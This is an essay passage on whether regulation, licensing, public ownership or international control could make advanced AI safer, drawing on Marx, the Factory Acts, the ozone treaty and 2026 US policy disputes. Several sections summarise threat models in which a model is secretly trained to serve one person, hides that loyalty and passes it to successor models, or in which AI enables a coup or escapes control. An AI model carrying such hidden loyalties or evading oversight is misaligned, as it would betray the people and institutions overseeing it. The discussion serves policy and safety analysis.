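These laws worked because of details that seem trivial. The 1844 Act made owners set the factory clock by a public one, such as the nearest railway clock, and post a notice of working hours and mealtimes. It also counted every young worker's day from the moment the first of them started in the morning, so an inspector no longer had to work out where each child had been since dawn.

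Enforcement nearly failed anyway. According to Marx, inspectors asked a mill owner, Eskrigge, to drop a planned relay system. Another spinner, probably a relative of his, was then tried by the Stockport magistrates for using the same system. Three of the four magistrates were cotton spinners, and Eskrigge led them. They acquitted the man, and Eskrigge introduced the system in his own mill. Leonard Horner, the inspector for Lancashire, brought ten prosecutions in seven districts, but the magistrates supported him in only one. The Home Secretary told inspectors to stop prosecuting relays unless they had reason to think someone was working too long. The inspector for Scotland complied, but his English colleagues said a minister had no power to suspend the law and kept prosecuting. In February 1850 the Court of Exchequer ruled that the 1844 Act's wording made it meaningless on this point.

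Workers then held threatening meetings in Lancashire and Yorkshire, inspectors warned the government about the rising tension, and some owners complained that the law now differed from one parish to the next. The compromise of 1850 followed within six months.

In his 1864 Inaugural Address to the International Working Men's Association, Marx attributes the ten-hour law to a thirty-year struggle by workers who took advantage of a split between landowners and manufacturers. The manufacturers had abolished the tariffs that kept grain prices high, and landowners in Parliament wanted revenge. He calls the law "the victory of a principle", because society had overruled the market on how long people should work. The regulated industries grew, although economists had predicted that the law would ruin British industry. In *Capital*, Marx writes that the owners of these industries later compared them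 proudly with industries that were still unregulated.

Marx didn't think laws shortening the working day were enough. In the same address, he argued that landowners and capitalists will always use their political privileges to defend their economic monopolies, so workers must win political power. Owners also found ways to get more out of a shorter day, such as running the machines faster.

Even so, the Factory Acts disprove the claim that a state run largely by property owners can't restrain them. But such laws can be slow to work. Nearly twenty years passed between the 1833 Act and the end of the relay system, though inspectors could see the harm throughout. If one uncontrolled AI system could kill everyone, a law that took twenty years to enforce would be of little use.

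### Did the ozone treaty depend on a substitute?

Governments have dealt with one planetary hazard more quickly while leaving the industry in private hands. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals used in refrigerators and aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that protects life from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, resisted regulation for years. It began to support international limits in 1986, a year after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica.

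In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, countries agreed to halve their production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, and they later agreed to end it altogether. The treaty restricted trade with countries that stayed out, and a fund set up soon afterwards helped poorer countries pay for the change. Every country eventually joined, and production of the controlled chemicals has fallen by about 99 per cent. Scientists can also detect violations from a distance. In 2018 they reported unexpected emissions of one banned CFC. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and the emissions fell again.

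AI resembles this case in some ways. A few companies do most of the dangerous work, the harm would cross borders, and trade restrictions could put pressure on countries that refuse to join, because few firms can make the most advanced chips. Data centres that use as much power as a city are also hard to hide, although outsiders can't tell from electricity use what a company is training.

But a Marxist can reasonably say that the Montreal Protocol worked because capitalists such as DuPont could make money by selling a replacement for CFCs. Governments also had no military reason to want better CFCs, whereas they want better AI for their armies and intelligence agencies.

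The nearest AI equivalent would be a rule that let companies sell today's models, or narrow systems for tasks such as predicting protein shapes, but stopped them from training much more capable general models. They could still earn a lot of money, especially if every rival faced the same rule. But they would lose the prospect of automating most work, which would be a much greater sacrifice than switching chemicals because that prospect is probably a large part of what their shareholders have paid for.

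### The order that took Fable 5 offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to deny all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, access to Fable 5 and the less restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the company could be sure of complying only by disabling both models for all customers.

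The government apparently feared a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a trusted partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found it. Anthropic replied that the method exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Aydoğan Ağlarcı's *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (2026) reports the company's claim that applying the same standard to everyone "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

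The government lifted the order after eighteen days. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had promised to address security risks and to work with officials on "protocols and standards" for future models. Neither side disclosed what technical changes it had made.

Officials shut down Anthropic's newest product in an afternoon, without a trial or a new law, even though investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion and it had just begun preparing to sell shares to the public. This counts against the view that AI companies simply control the government.

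A defender of direct control could answer that other capitalists were behind the order. According to the World Socialist Web Site's *US government forces shutdown of Anthropic’s most powerful AI models* (2026), Amazon's chief executive and at least five other firms had raised concerns with the government two days earlier. Miliband says in *The capitalist state*, an earlier reply to a critic, that a dominant class can contain separate elites and still be dominant. This is true, but the theory predicts very little if it counts both government help for a company and government punishment of the same company as obedience to capital. Amazon is also a major investor in Anthropic and sells its models, so it had something to lose from the shutdown.

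The World Socialist Web Site sees the order as a sign of the "growing fusion of the capitalist state with the technology monopolies" and of a quarrel within the ruling class about how to use AI for war, particularly against China. It doesn't consider the order a victory for safety or for the public. In its view, Anthropic objected to losing control and had no objection in principle to military work. It trusts neither the government nor the companies, and wants workers to expropriate the companies and run them democratically.

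Some good evidence supports the claim of "fusion". An official told Axios that the result was "a de-facto licensing regime", and that companies "will not screw with the White House". The government was also pursuing a classified contract to use Anthropic's technology at the National Security Agency. But "fusion" is too vague to explain why the two sides were fighting.

Miliband's later idea of a partnership fits better, because it allows the state to pursue its own idea of national security at a company's expense. It also helps to explain an earlier dispute. The Indian Express's *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic's Mythos and Fable* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk in March, after the company insisted on safeguards against mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government punished Anthropic again in June, this time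 because its restrictions seemed too loose rather than too tight.

Block could point out that the order was short and left officials with more power than before. But his theory would have led us to expect officials to be more cautious at the start, since so much American growth depended on AI.

The order shows that the US government can quickly cut off customers' access to a privately owned model, but not that it can prevent a loss of control. Recursive self-improvement would happen inside the company, probably before customers had access to the model, and the order didn't require Anthropic to stop training.

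### Promises, fines and the power to recall

Ten days before the order, Trump had set up a system for the government to vet advanced models for up to a month before release. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) reports that companies could choose whether to take part. But CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that OpenAI soon limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and that Altman complained about "the government picking the customers".

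The government took a much gentler approach in September. Trump met technology executives at the White House on the 29th and praised "self-regulation". Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg, OpenAI's Brockman and the heads of Google and Nvidia signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" that promised internal controls and external review. The listed controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but not loss of human control. World Socialist Web Site's *Trump condemns regulation in meeting with technology oligarchs* (2026) says the accord names no penalty and no body to enforce it.

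The accord is what a believer in direct control would expect. The article goes further, saying that the administration had shown "total subservience" to the oligarchy. But in June the same website had accused the state of claiming the power to decide what companies may build. The website could reconcile these claims by saying that the government defers to the companies except where it sees a threat to national security. That view is quite plausible and close to Miliband's.

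A company that breaks the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps an angry call from the president. This gives the two developers little extra reason to slow down.

American states have gone further in law. Illinois, for example, has banned companies from offering therapy by AI, but the ban covers one use of AI and does not restrict the training of dangerous models. California deals with frontier models directly. In 2024 its governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to test them and made the developers liable for certain catastrophic harms. He argued that the bill singled out large models whether or not they were used in risky ways. He also mentioned that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, a fact Block would expect a governor to consider.

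A milder law passed a year later. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it gives some protection to employees who reveal dangers. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Publishing the plans may still help, because outsiders can then show when a company has broken its own rules.

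The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue rate, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. A company that hoped to win the whole AI market might be willing to pay even this. The Commission can also restrict or recall a model, which would be harder to ignore because the company would lose European customers. But Europe can't easily stop an American company from training a model in Texas and using it privately.

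### Who would inspect the laboratories?

AI safety researchers who want binding rules usually argue that punishment after a disaster comes too late, because no company could pay the damages and no court would be left to hear the case if everyone died. They therefore want someone to check the most capable models before companies release or even train them. In 2023 the policy researcher Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI, proposed safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and possibly licences for frontier models.

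Under a licensing system, a developer would have to show that a model was acceptably safe, and a regulator who wasn't convinced could refuse the license. This would deal with the race between companies within a country, because a careful company would know that its rivals needed permission too.

Some companies say they want something similar. Semafor reported that Amodei called for a new American regulator for frontier AI shortly before the June order. When the order came, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its objection was reasonable, although it is easy to be cynical about a company that favours such a power and objects the first time officials use something like it. Officials gave few details of their concern, and developers can't learn how to build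 a safer model from a regulator that can't explain its decisions.

Marxists reply that companies would capture the regulator. It would need experts, and most of them work for the companies or used to. It would also need the companies' internal evidence, and Anthropic redacted much of its own when METR investigated its research. Large companies could afford the paperwork better than small ones, so a licence might protect their profits without making their models much safer. Damon complains that companies want to choose their own evaluators. Marx described a similar conflict of interest in *Capital*, where the mill owner Eskrigge sat as a magistrate at Stockport and acquitted another mill owner of using a shift system that Eskrigge had devised.

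The objection is serious, but the history in *Capital* suggests how to respond. The factory inspectors worked for the state, published regular reports, and kept prosecuting when a minister told them to stop. They were most effective when the law gave them something simple to check. A licensing authority could have its own laboratory and budget, bar its staff from working for the companies for several years after they leave, and limit something measurable, such as computing power. Better methods let developers do more with less computing power, so it is only a rough guide to danger, and the limits would have to come down over time.

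Marx would probably add that inspectors need the support of a movement. The Factory Acts survived the defeat in court because workers in Lancashire and Yorkshire were ready to cause trouble. Much of the public anger about AI, however, concerns electricity bills and jobs, and a government could satisfy it with cheaper electricity without reducing the risk of extinction.

National licensing also does nothing about a race between states. Since 2023, Yudkowsky has called for an international agreement to cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, and for governments to track every advanced chip. He would back the agreement with force if necessary, including air strikes on illegal data centres. Most proposals are milder and rely on inspections and trade penalties. A Marxist who follows Lenin would expect capitalist powers to cheat as soon as a treaty threatened their advantage. Yet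 capitalist powers did agree to protect the ozone layer, and during the Cold War the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear weapons while each feared the other.

A licensing authority would also have to refuse models that its own government wanted. If it decided that a system was too dangerous to use, but the National Security Agency thought the system could find weaknesses in Chinese computers, the authority would need courts or a Congress willing to defend it against the president. Better rules for companies wouldn't solve this, because the pressure to take the risk would come from the state.

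## Would public ownership make advanced AI safer?

A government that can't regulate an AI company well enough from outside could own it instead. An owner can decide what the company builds, whereas the order against Fable 5 only cut off customers. In the summer of 2026, American socialists argued about whether the state should own AI, after Senator Bernie Sanders, who calls himself a democratic socialist, proposed taking half of the largest companies. They argued much more about wealth and jobs than about safety.

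### Half the shares

Sanders announced his plan in the New York Times on 1 June and released a bill on 18 June. Under the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a company with at least $200 million a year in AI-related receipts would pay a one-time tax, in shares, of 50 per cent of its equity. Companies with other businesses would have to separate them from the AI business. The shares would go into a public fund that pays out 5 per cent of its value each year, partly in cash to every American. Sanders's office says in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the first payment could be more than $1,000 per person.

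A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a list supplied by Congress, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than four could belong to the same party. One seat would be reserved for an expert in AI safety. The commissioners would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency. American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, points out that it would override company bylaws on issuing new shares.

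The bill also requires companies to hand over shares in exact proportion to those outstanding, which presumably means the public would get half of any shares with extra votes. This matters at Anthropic, where the founders hold a narrow majority of the votes. With half the votes, the commission could block a decision but couldn't pass one if everyone else opposed it. That may be enough for safety, since a worried owner mostly needs to be able to block decisions.

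Jacobin's *The Criticisms of Bernie’s AI Wealth Fund Idea Don’t Hold Up* (2026) lists three reasons Sanders gives for the fund: the public deserves compensation for the work the models learned from, voting shares would let the government steer the companies, and the gains would pay for dividends or public services. Only the second has much to do with safety, but it can support a better argument than the one Sanders makes.

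A fund that owned half of each developer in the earlier example would have no reason to make them race, so it would vote for caution even if it wanted only money. Public ownership also reduces the externality, because the owners are among the people a catastrophe would kill. American regulators usually value preventing a death at roughly $13 million. At that rate, $1,000 a year compensates a person for a yearly risk of death of about one in 13,000, but a developer that goes fast in the example adds a risk of one in ten.

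The plan's weakness is that funding the payout would probably end the public's veto. Anthropic was worth $1.3 trillion after its first day of trading, so paying its shareholders 5 per cent of that would cost $65 billion, nearly all of a year's revenue at its third-quarter rate. The fund would probably have to sell shares instead. If it sold 5 per cent of its holding every year, it would own 47.5 per cent of each company after the first sale, and the other shareholders could outvote it if they agreed. After ten years it would own about 30 per cent.

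Sanders wants legal limits on AI as well as public ownership. In September he and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI until a federal regulator has written safety rules, according to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a release from his office. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines superintelligence partly as AI that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", which some people would say today's models already do. HotNews.ro's *Senatorul american Bernie Sanders va declara Inteligența Artificială drept urgență națională* reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027.

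The two bills conflict, because a permanent ban on superintelligence would take away much of what investors are paying for and so shrink the fund. Voters who had come to expect a yearly cheque from the fund might then oppose the ban. Alaska has paid its residents from an oil fund since 1982, and in 1999 about 83 per cent of its voters rejected a plan to spend some of the fund's earnings on state government.

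Roll Call (2026) considers the ownership bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. Somin (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, argues that it violates the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Sanders calls the measure a tax, and courts would have to decide whether it is one.

### Socialists for and against

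Dustin Guastella supports Sanders in Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026). He argues that the public built AI and should own it, and that if taxpayers have to rescue the industry when the bubble bursts, they should get the companies in return, which mostly didn't happen with the banks in 2008. Jacobin's *Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI* (2026) argues for a public stake of more than half. It adds that executives who predict mass unemployment from their own products can hardly call partial nationalisation unfair. These are decent arguments about who should benefit from AI, but they don't show whether a public owner would stop a dangerous training run.

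Jacobin's *The Socialist Case Against Nationalizing AI* replies that AI is a weapon of class war from above. It argues that knowledge gives workers bargaining power as long as employers can't get it more cheaply elsewhere, and that investors are spending billions so that employers can get it from computers. Nationalising AI doesn't change what it does, so the article calls for a socialist movement against it.

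This is close to Saito's view that capitalism shapes the technology itself. It is too sweeping a claim to cover everything AI does, because predicting a protein's shape doesn't obviously cheapen anyone's labour. But it is a good objection to Sanders's fund, which would profit when AI companies did, including when they profited by replacing workers. A movement against AI might also reduce the risk of losing control of AI by slowing its development, though supporters would have joined for other reasons.

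In an article for the World Socialist Web Site (2026), published before the bill's text, Evan Blake makes the opposite objection, that Sanders's plan leaves the owners in place. He argues that the state would be a "junior partner" to the oligarchs, while the working class would "own nothing, control nothing and decide nothing". He also predicts that a government with half the shares would have to prop up their price, and calls the plan a framework for a future bailout. The bill forbids using the fund's money to bail out AI companies, but Congress could still find the money elsewhere, so the ban does not refute Blake's prediction.

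Blake's deeper objection is that the American state is not the American people. He says the military used Claude to generate more than 1,000 bombing targets on the first day of the war against Iran, and that public shares would put the Pentagon in the companies' boardrooms. He wants workers to expropriate the companies and run them as public utilities, with no jobs lost to AI. Workers' Voice (2026), another socialist group, likewise demands "100% public ownership under the democratic control of working people".

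Blake doesn't explain how workers would judge whether a model was safe to build, and there is some reason to doubt that his comrades would favour waiting if they owned the technology. *Socialism AI answers the New York Times* (2026), written by the World Socialist Web Site's own chatbot, rejects moratoriums on data centres because they would freeze a tool of human liberation. It quotes Trotsky's line that the wage-slave "can only be freed through the machine".

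In *Nationalization* (2026), John Case argues that the debate is about the wrong question. AI has outgrown national borders, he says, and putting it under one state could strengthen the rivalry between nations that makes it dangerous. He wants to internationalise AI and its energy supply. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) reports a similar warning from Cecilia Rikap, who calls American nationalisation a "nationalist trap" because people everywhere supplied the data.

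The same article makes probably the most useful point in the dispute, which is that socialists keep treating democracy as a question of who owns the stock. It observes that even Trump wants the government to have a large stake in these companies. Altman does too, up to a point. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) report that he asked for a meeting with Sanders, and according to Blake he objected only to the figure of 50 per cent. Their support doesn't make the proposal bad, but Altman presumably doesn't expect it to stop him from building what he wants.

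### If the companies fail

Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders came to support nationalisation without relying on Marx. In June they opposed Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed AI sovereign wealth fund. In *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) argue that a government with shares in Nvidia would want it to sell more chips, like its other shareholders. They say that Norway's stakes in oil companies have made its government slower to act on the climate and have not made the companies greener. They preferred to tax the energy that data centres use and to build a public model that private ones would have to compete with.

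Two months later, Schneier and Sanders's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposed turning both companies into public agencies if they collapse. National laboratories would do the research, and public utilities would run the data centres, much as they supply water. The two essays are more consistent than they look, because a public agency has no share price, whereas a government that owns half of a listed company benefits when the share price rises.

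They also think public laboratories could cooperate, instead of each training ever larger models to impress investors, and could aim at useful tools instead of artificial general intelligence. If the laboratories changed their aim in this way, AI would be a good deal safer, because they would no longer be trying to build what AI safety researchers fear. But Congress could impose the same aim on private companies by law, and a later Congress could tell the national laboratories to build general intelligence for the Air Force.

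Anthropic's listing in November showed that the markets haven't rejected it yet. Until they do, this is a plan for an emergency.

### Who would decide, and by what standard?

Marxists often say that society would manage technology rationally once the technology was publicly owned. Someone would still have to decide whether to train a particular advanced AI model, and they would need to know enough to estimate its benefits and its risk of disaster and weigh one against the other.

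The economist Aaron Benanav has proposed how a society might make such choices, in two essays for New Left Review that The Ideas Letter describes in detail. He thinks capitalism went wrong by maximising only profit and Soviet socialism by maximising only gross output. He wants people to choose politically between several goals, such as free time, good work, care and a healthy environment, without converting them into a single number.

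To make this possible, Benanav proposes two separate kinds of money. People would buy what they consume with credits that they can't trade. Firms would use "points" that they could spend only on production and investment, and they couldn't hoard their earnings. Democratically governed Investment Boards, advised by councils of workers, consumers, local people and experts, would hand out points for new projects. An open statistical system, the Data Matrix, would show everyone the consequences of a choice, such as how many homes a region could build if it also shortened the working week. Artists and movements would get public money to try out new ways of living, and what they learned could change the goals.

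The attractive part of Benanav's system for AI safety is its control over investment. Anthropic can train a larger model because investors give it money. Under this system, a laboratory that wanted ten times as much computing power would have to ask a board publicly for the points. The board could refuse before anyone had built anything, and no investor would lose a fortune as a result.

But the Data Matrix could not show the board how likely a model is to escape control. Meters record how much electricity the training would use, but no meter records that risk, so the board would have to ask engineers, who disagree. If the board voted fairly to accept what it believed was a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the real risk was 10 per cent, the decision would be democratic but would expose people to ten times the risk they had agreed to. Voting can settle how much risk people will accept,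 but estimating and reducing the actual risk is technical work that any owner would need done.

The Ideas Letter's essay instead criticizes Benanav for assuming that people form their values outside production and then apply them to technology. With AI, people form their values partly by using it. Nobody voted to make talking to chatbots part of everyday life, and people are working out what they think of it while they do it. The essay concludes that they have "no stable vantage point from which to govern". It proposes many municipal, cooperative and artistic AI projects, each trying out different uses, instead of one set of boards applying agreed criteria.

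This is true of friendship and schoolwork, and it becomes more serious as models become more persuasive. A board that asks an AI system whether to build a better one risks being swayed by it. But people can decide that they don't want to lose control of their machines even without a very stable point of view. The essay's many experiments also suit some kinds of AI better than others. A city can safely try out a small model trained on its own documents, but if a hundred cities each tried to build the most capable model in the world, they would be racing one another even without shareholders.

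### Does Hayek's objection apply?

The best-known argument against economic planning comes from the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argues that the knowledge an economy depends on is scattered among millions of people, and that much of it concerns particular places and moments. For example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price rises. Everyone who uses tin then uses less of it, without needing to know what happened. A planner would have to collect all that knowledge in one place, which Hayek argues is impossible.

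The Polish economist Oskar Lange answered in the 1960s that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second. Paul Cockshott and Allin Cottrell developed a much fuller scheme for computer planning in *Towards a New Socialism* (1993). Beams now says that AI has eliminated the objection. AI helps with part of it, because it can process reports, sensor readings and customer complaints in volumes that no ministry could have read.

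Hayek could reply that people discover much of this knowledge only when they have to make a real choice, so it isn't in any report. People also misreport what they know. Soviet planners raised a factory's target whenever the factory beat it, so managers hid how much they could produce. An AI planner that relied on their reports would have used false figures. Planning by AI also can't be the way to make AI safe, because a society would have to be confident that an AI system was under control before letting it run the economy.

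On the narrower question of safety, though, Hayek's argument is weaker than it first seems. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, places proposals to nationalise AI in a long line of calls for central control of new technology. But a decision not to train one enormous model concerns a few companies and a few dozen data centres, while planning an economy means setting the price of tin and every other good. Market prices also contain very little information about the risk of extinction, since no one could collect on a bet that it would happen.

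Part of his argument does carry over, because knowledge about danger is scattered too. Usually a few engineers have seen something go wrong, and the people in charge need to hear about it.

### Chernobyl and the Soviet germ weapons

In 1983, tests at a reactor in Lithuania showed Soviet engineers a flaw in the similar reactors used at Chernobyl. The control rods had graphite sections at the end, so lowering fully raised rods into the core could briefly increase the power before reducing it. The operators at Chernobyl didn't know how dangerous this could be. During a badly run test in the early hours of 26 April 1986, they had pulled nearly all the rods out. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, the reactor exploded.

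The Chernobyl reactor belonged to the Soviet state, and no private owner profited from it. Its designers still left out the kind of containment building common in the West, partly to save money, and the ministry had electricity targets to meet. The government told its citizens about the accident two days later, after a Swedish power station had detected the radiation. An international group of nuclear experts first put most of the blame on the operators, but in 1992 it gave much more weight to the reactor's design and to the institutions that had kept quiet about its flaws.

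The Soviet germ-weapons programme is a worse case, because it was deliberate. In 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons. It then set up Biopreparat, which looked like a civilian pharmaceutical organisation but secretly developed plague, anthrax and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, its deputy director until 1992, says in *Biohazard* (1999) that it employed tens of thousands of people. He had believed that the Americans were cheating too, and changed his mind only when he toured their old facilities in 1991.

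In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a laboratory at Sverdlovsk run by the army, not Biopreparat. At least 66 people died. Officials blamed bad meat for more than a decade. Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed in 1994 that nearly all the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

These cases disprove the claim that dangerous technology is safe once nobody owns it for profit. A Marxist can fairly reply that the Soviet Union wasn't democratic. Workers at Chernobyl couldn't elect their managers or read about the fault in a newspaper, and people in Sverdlovsk couldn't vote against having an anthrax factory nearby. If they could have, things might well have gone differently.

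The reply gets some support from France, where a company mostly or wholly owned by the state has run dozens of reactors for decades without an accident comparable to Chernobyl. Private ownership didn't prevent the Fukushima disaster, which the Japanese parliament's inquiry blamed on collusion between the government, the regulators and the private company that ran the plant. So ownership seems to matter less than whether outsiders can see what is happening and object.

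Democratic oversight is weakest in national security, where AI may end up. In December 1949 the American government deliberately released radioactive iodine from its plutonium works at Hanford, in Washington State, to test ways of detecting Soviet plants. People who lived downwind found out in 1986. Until then, they couldn't use their votes to object to the release because they didn't know about it. If the state takes over advanced AI for national security, citizens may know less about the laboratories than they do now, even though they would own them.

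### What does China show?

China is the only large country where a ruling Marxist party has to decide what to do about advanced AI. Since 2023 Xi Jinping has called for "new quality productive forces", a phrase drawn from Marx's theory that he uses to mean growth led by science and advanced technology, including AI. In January 2024 Xi added that relations of production must adapt to these forces, which is the central idea of Marx's 1859 Preface.

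Marx expected the adaptation to be a revolution against private owners, but Xi means reforms to research, education, finance and markets, and private owners are benefiting greatly from them. DeepSeek belongs mainly to Liang Wenfeng, who made his money with a hedge fund, and Alibaba and Tencent trade on stock exchanges. The party exerts control in other ways, including through its branches inside companies. In 2021 a state-backed fund took 1 per cent of a ByteDance subsidiary and a seat on its board. In 2020 regulators stopped the financial company Ant from listing its shares two days before trading was due to begin. The Chinese state therefore has a great deal of control over these companies despite owning hardly any of their shares. Sanders's plan to take half the shares may not bring much control.

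The Chinese government has used its control over AI companies mostly to regulate the content that models produce. Rules in force since August 2023 require companies to register certain public AI services, have their security assessed, and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". The rules don't cover models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so they wouldn't apply to recursive self-improvement inside a laboratory.

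Chinese officials take loss of control seriously in their public statements. A national standards committee listed it among the risks of AI in a non-binding safety framework issued in September 2024, and in April 2025 Xi called for early warning and emergency response systems. Four months later his government set a target for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027. The party's plans for growth depend on AI, which gives it reasons to develop and deploy the technology quickly regardless of who owns companies such as DeepSeek.

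Many Marxists, including most Trotskyists, regard China as capitalist and would say that its example proves nothing about socialism. China's example still shows that a government can believe in Marx's theory of history and conclude from it that private AI companies should grow faster.

### One project, and who commands it

AI safety researchers have their own reason to worry about public ownership. If the state puts the most capable AI in one place, whoever runs it may become too powerful to remove. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar and published by the research group Forethought, argues that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed the help of soldiers and officials, who can refuse, but that advanced AI could do their work instead.

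Davidson and his colleagues describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems that obey only him. Someone inside a laboratory could train a model to look law-abiding while secretly serving one person, and the model could pass this loyalty on to the models it helps build. Or a few people could keep for themselves a system far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. These dangers exist in private companies too, so they aren't an argument for leaving Amodei or Altman in charge.

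Successful alignment could make such a coup easier, because the system would follow the plotter's orders perfectly. Davidson and his colleagues therefore want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, whoever asks. They also want outside experts to check models for secret loyalties, and they want several institutions to have access to the strongest systems so that none has a monopoly.

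Others have argued for a monopoly, or something near it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the American government would take over the development of superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He thought it should, because a startup can't protect its models from Chinese spies, and because he trusted an elected government's chain of command more than a chief executive. The government wouldn't have to seize anything. Kalash (2026) argues that nationalisation usually begins with equity stakes, procurement and national-security vetoes, and that in this sense it has already begun.

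In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson tentatively opposed merging the Western AGI projects. A merger would end the race between the Western companies, but the merged project could have more money and better chips, and China might respond by speeding up. They thought the effect on racing and security was uncertain, but saw the concentration of power as a clear drawback.

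In the example with two developers, which is only a rough guide, a merger that made both careful would cut the risk of catastrophe from 22 per cent to 2. If a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as the catastrophe, the merger would still be worthwhile as long as it raised the chance of dictatorship by less than 20 percentage points. This seemingly large margin would shrink if a foreign rival remained to race against, because the merger would then reduce the risk of catastrophe by less.

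A single project would also make problems harder to discover. At present, a researcher at one company can test another company's claims, and METR can publish at least some of what it learns at Anthropic. Coxon resigned in a post on X, for which he might have gone to prison if he had worked on a classified government project.

An international project could avoid some of this, and Case is not alone in supporting one. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed giving one multinational body the exclusive right to develop the most advanced AI and banning everyone else from doing so. This would end the race between states as well as companies, if states obeyed the ban. It would also concentrate more power than any national project could. But the member governments would distrust one another, and they could use that distrust to limit the body's power, for instance by requiring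 several of them to consent separately before anyone trained a larger model.

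## What happens to workers' power if AI replaces their labour?

Somebody would have to make the present owners accept any of these arrangements, and Marxists expect workers to do it. Marx and Engels write in The Communist Manifesto that the bourgeoisie produces "its own grave-diggers", because it brings workers together and can't make a profit without them. If AI could do all the work, workers could no longer stop production by striking.

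Suppose a worker earns $50,000 a year and produces goods worth $80,000. If nobody can replace her, a year's strike costs her employer the $30,000 he would have made. If an AI system can do the same job for $10,000, he can replace her when she strikes and make $70,000, which is $40,000 more than he made by employing her.

Automating only part of the work can give the remaining workers more power. Container ships and cranes eliminated most dock jobs, but the dockers who remained could still close a port. In October 2024, dockworkers on the American Atlantic and Gulf coasts struck for three days and won a pay rise of about 62 per cent over six years. Workers' leverage may therefore grow while jobs disappear, until machines take over the last essential task.

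Marx knew that employers buy machines partly to weaken workers. He writes in *Capital* that one could compile a history of inventions made since 1830 solely to arm capital against workers' revolts. His main example is the self-acting mule, a spinning machine that manufacturers wanted because skilled spinners kept striking. The machine disappointed the manufacturers, because the men who minded it kept their position for decades and built strong unions, as the economic historian William Lazonick found.

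Grigera makes the same objection about AI in *General Purpose, Specific Consequences*. He accepts that capital uses AI to discipline workers but disputes the assumption that it succeeds. His objection is a good reason to doubt predictions about the next few years, but it is weaker against predictions of full automation, because the self-acting mule still needed a minder.

### A machine or a worker?

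An AI that could do any job would not fit easily into Marx's categories. In his theory, a machine only passes its own value on to the product, while a worker, who sells her capacity to work, creates new value. Marx also thought that human labour is purposeful. He writes that the worst architect is better than the best bee because the architect plans the structure in his head before building it. A model that drafts a program's design before writing the code does something similar, unlike a power loom.

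In *Inhuman Power* (2019), Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff define AI as software's ability to make reasonable generalisations from limited data in a given time, according to *Marxism and Artificial Intelligence*, a sympathetic discussion of the book. On this definition, a machine doesn't need a body, and it is more intelligent if it generalises faster and across more subjects. The three argue that Marx had no good reason to reserve labour for human beings. An artificial general intelligence could have the flexibility that makes labour power special, so capitalism might continue without human workers. They think capital on its present course could make humanity obsolete, and that only a communist revolution would prevent this.

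Comparing AI to a wage worker is difficult because the worker owns the capacity she sells, whereas a company owns its model. Slavery is a closer comparison. Marx notes in a footnote that the ancients called a slave a speaking tool, to distinguish him from the ox, which could only half speak, and from the silent plough. If a general AI were a speaking tool, its refusal to work would be both a strike and a failure of alignment, and its owner would want to prevent it in either case. The refusal would not benefit human workers unless the AI also cared about them.

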